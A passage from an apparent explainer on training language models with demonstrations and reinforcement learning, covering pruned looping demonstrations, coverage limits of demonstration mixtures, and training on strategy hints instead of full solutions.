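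In *HaPRL*, some demonstrations consisted largely of repeated sentences or stock phrases for recovering from a mistake. The model kept both patterns after fine-tuning and got stuck in endless loops when it generated its own responses, so the developers removed about 700 of the 6,757 demonstrations before training.

### When nobody can demonstrate the behavior

The mixture bound guarantees coverage only of behaviors that the demonstrations contain. If a behavior never appears in them, a mixture with 1 percent demonstrations lowers its probability from 1 in a million to 0.99 in a million. This limit matters most for tasks where people can recognize a better answer than any they could write.

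After a model learns to imitate demonstrations, reinforcement learning can favor the best of the demonstrated responses or combine parts of several. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitating human reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of the examples, but this is true only of imitation without reinforcement learning afterward.

Demonstrating the parts of a solution may be enough if the model sometimes combines them, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' string experiment. Another option is to suggest approaches without knowing which one works. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) gave a model varied strategy hints that contained no correct solution. After training, the model's average pass@1 was 43.8 percent. Training with openings from correct solutions gave 41.5 percent, even with the best opening length chosen for each benchmark.

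A model given a strategy hint must still complete a solution it hasn't been shown. Qu and colleagues expect the model to lack the knowledge it needs for some problems, so that even the start of a correct solution won't help. They suggest that these problems may require training directly on the solution, which someone would first have to find.
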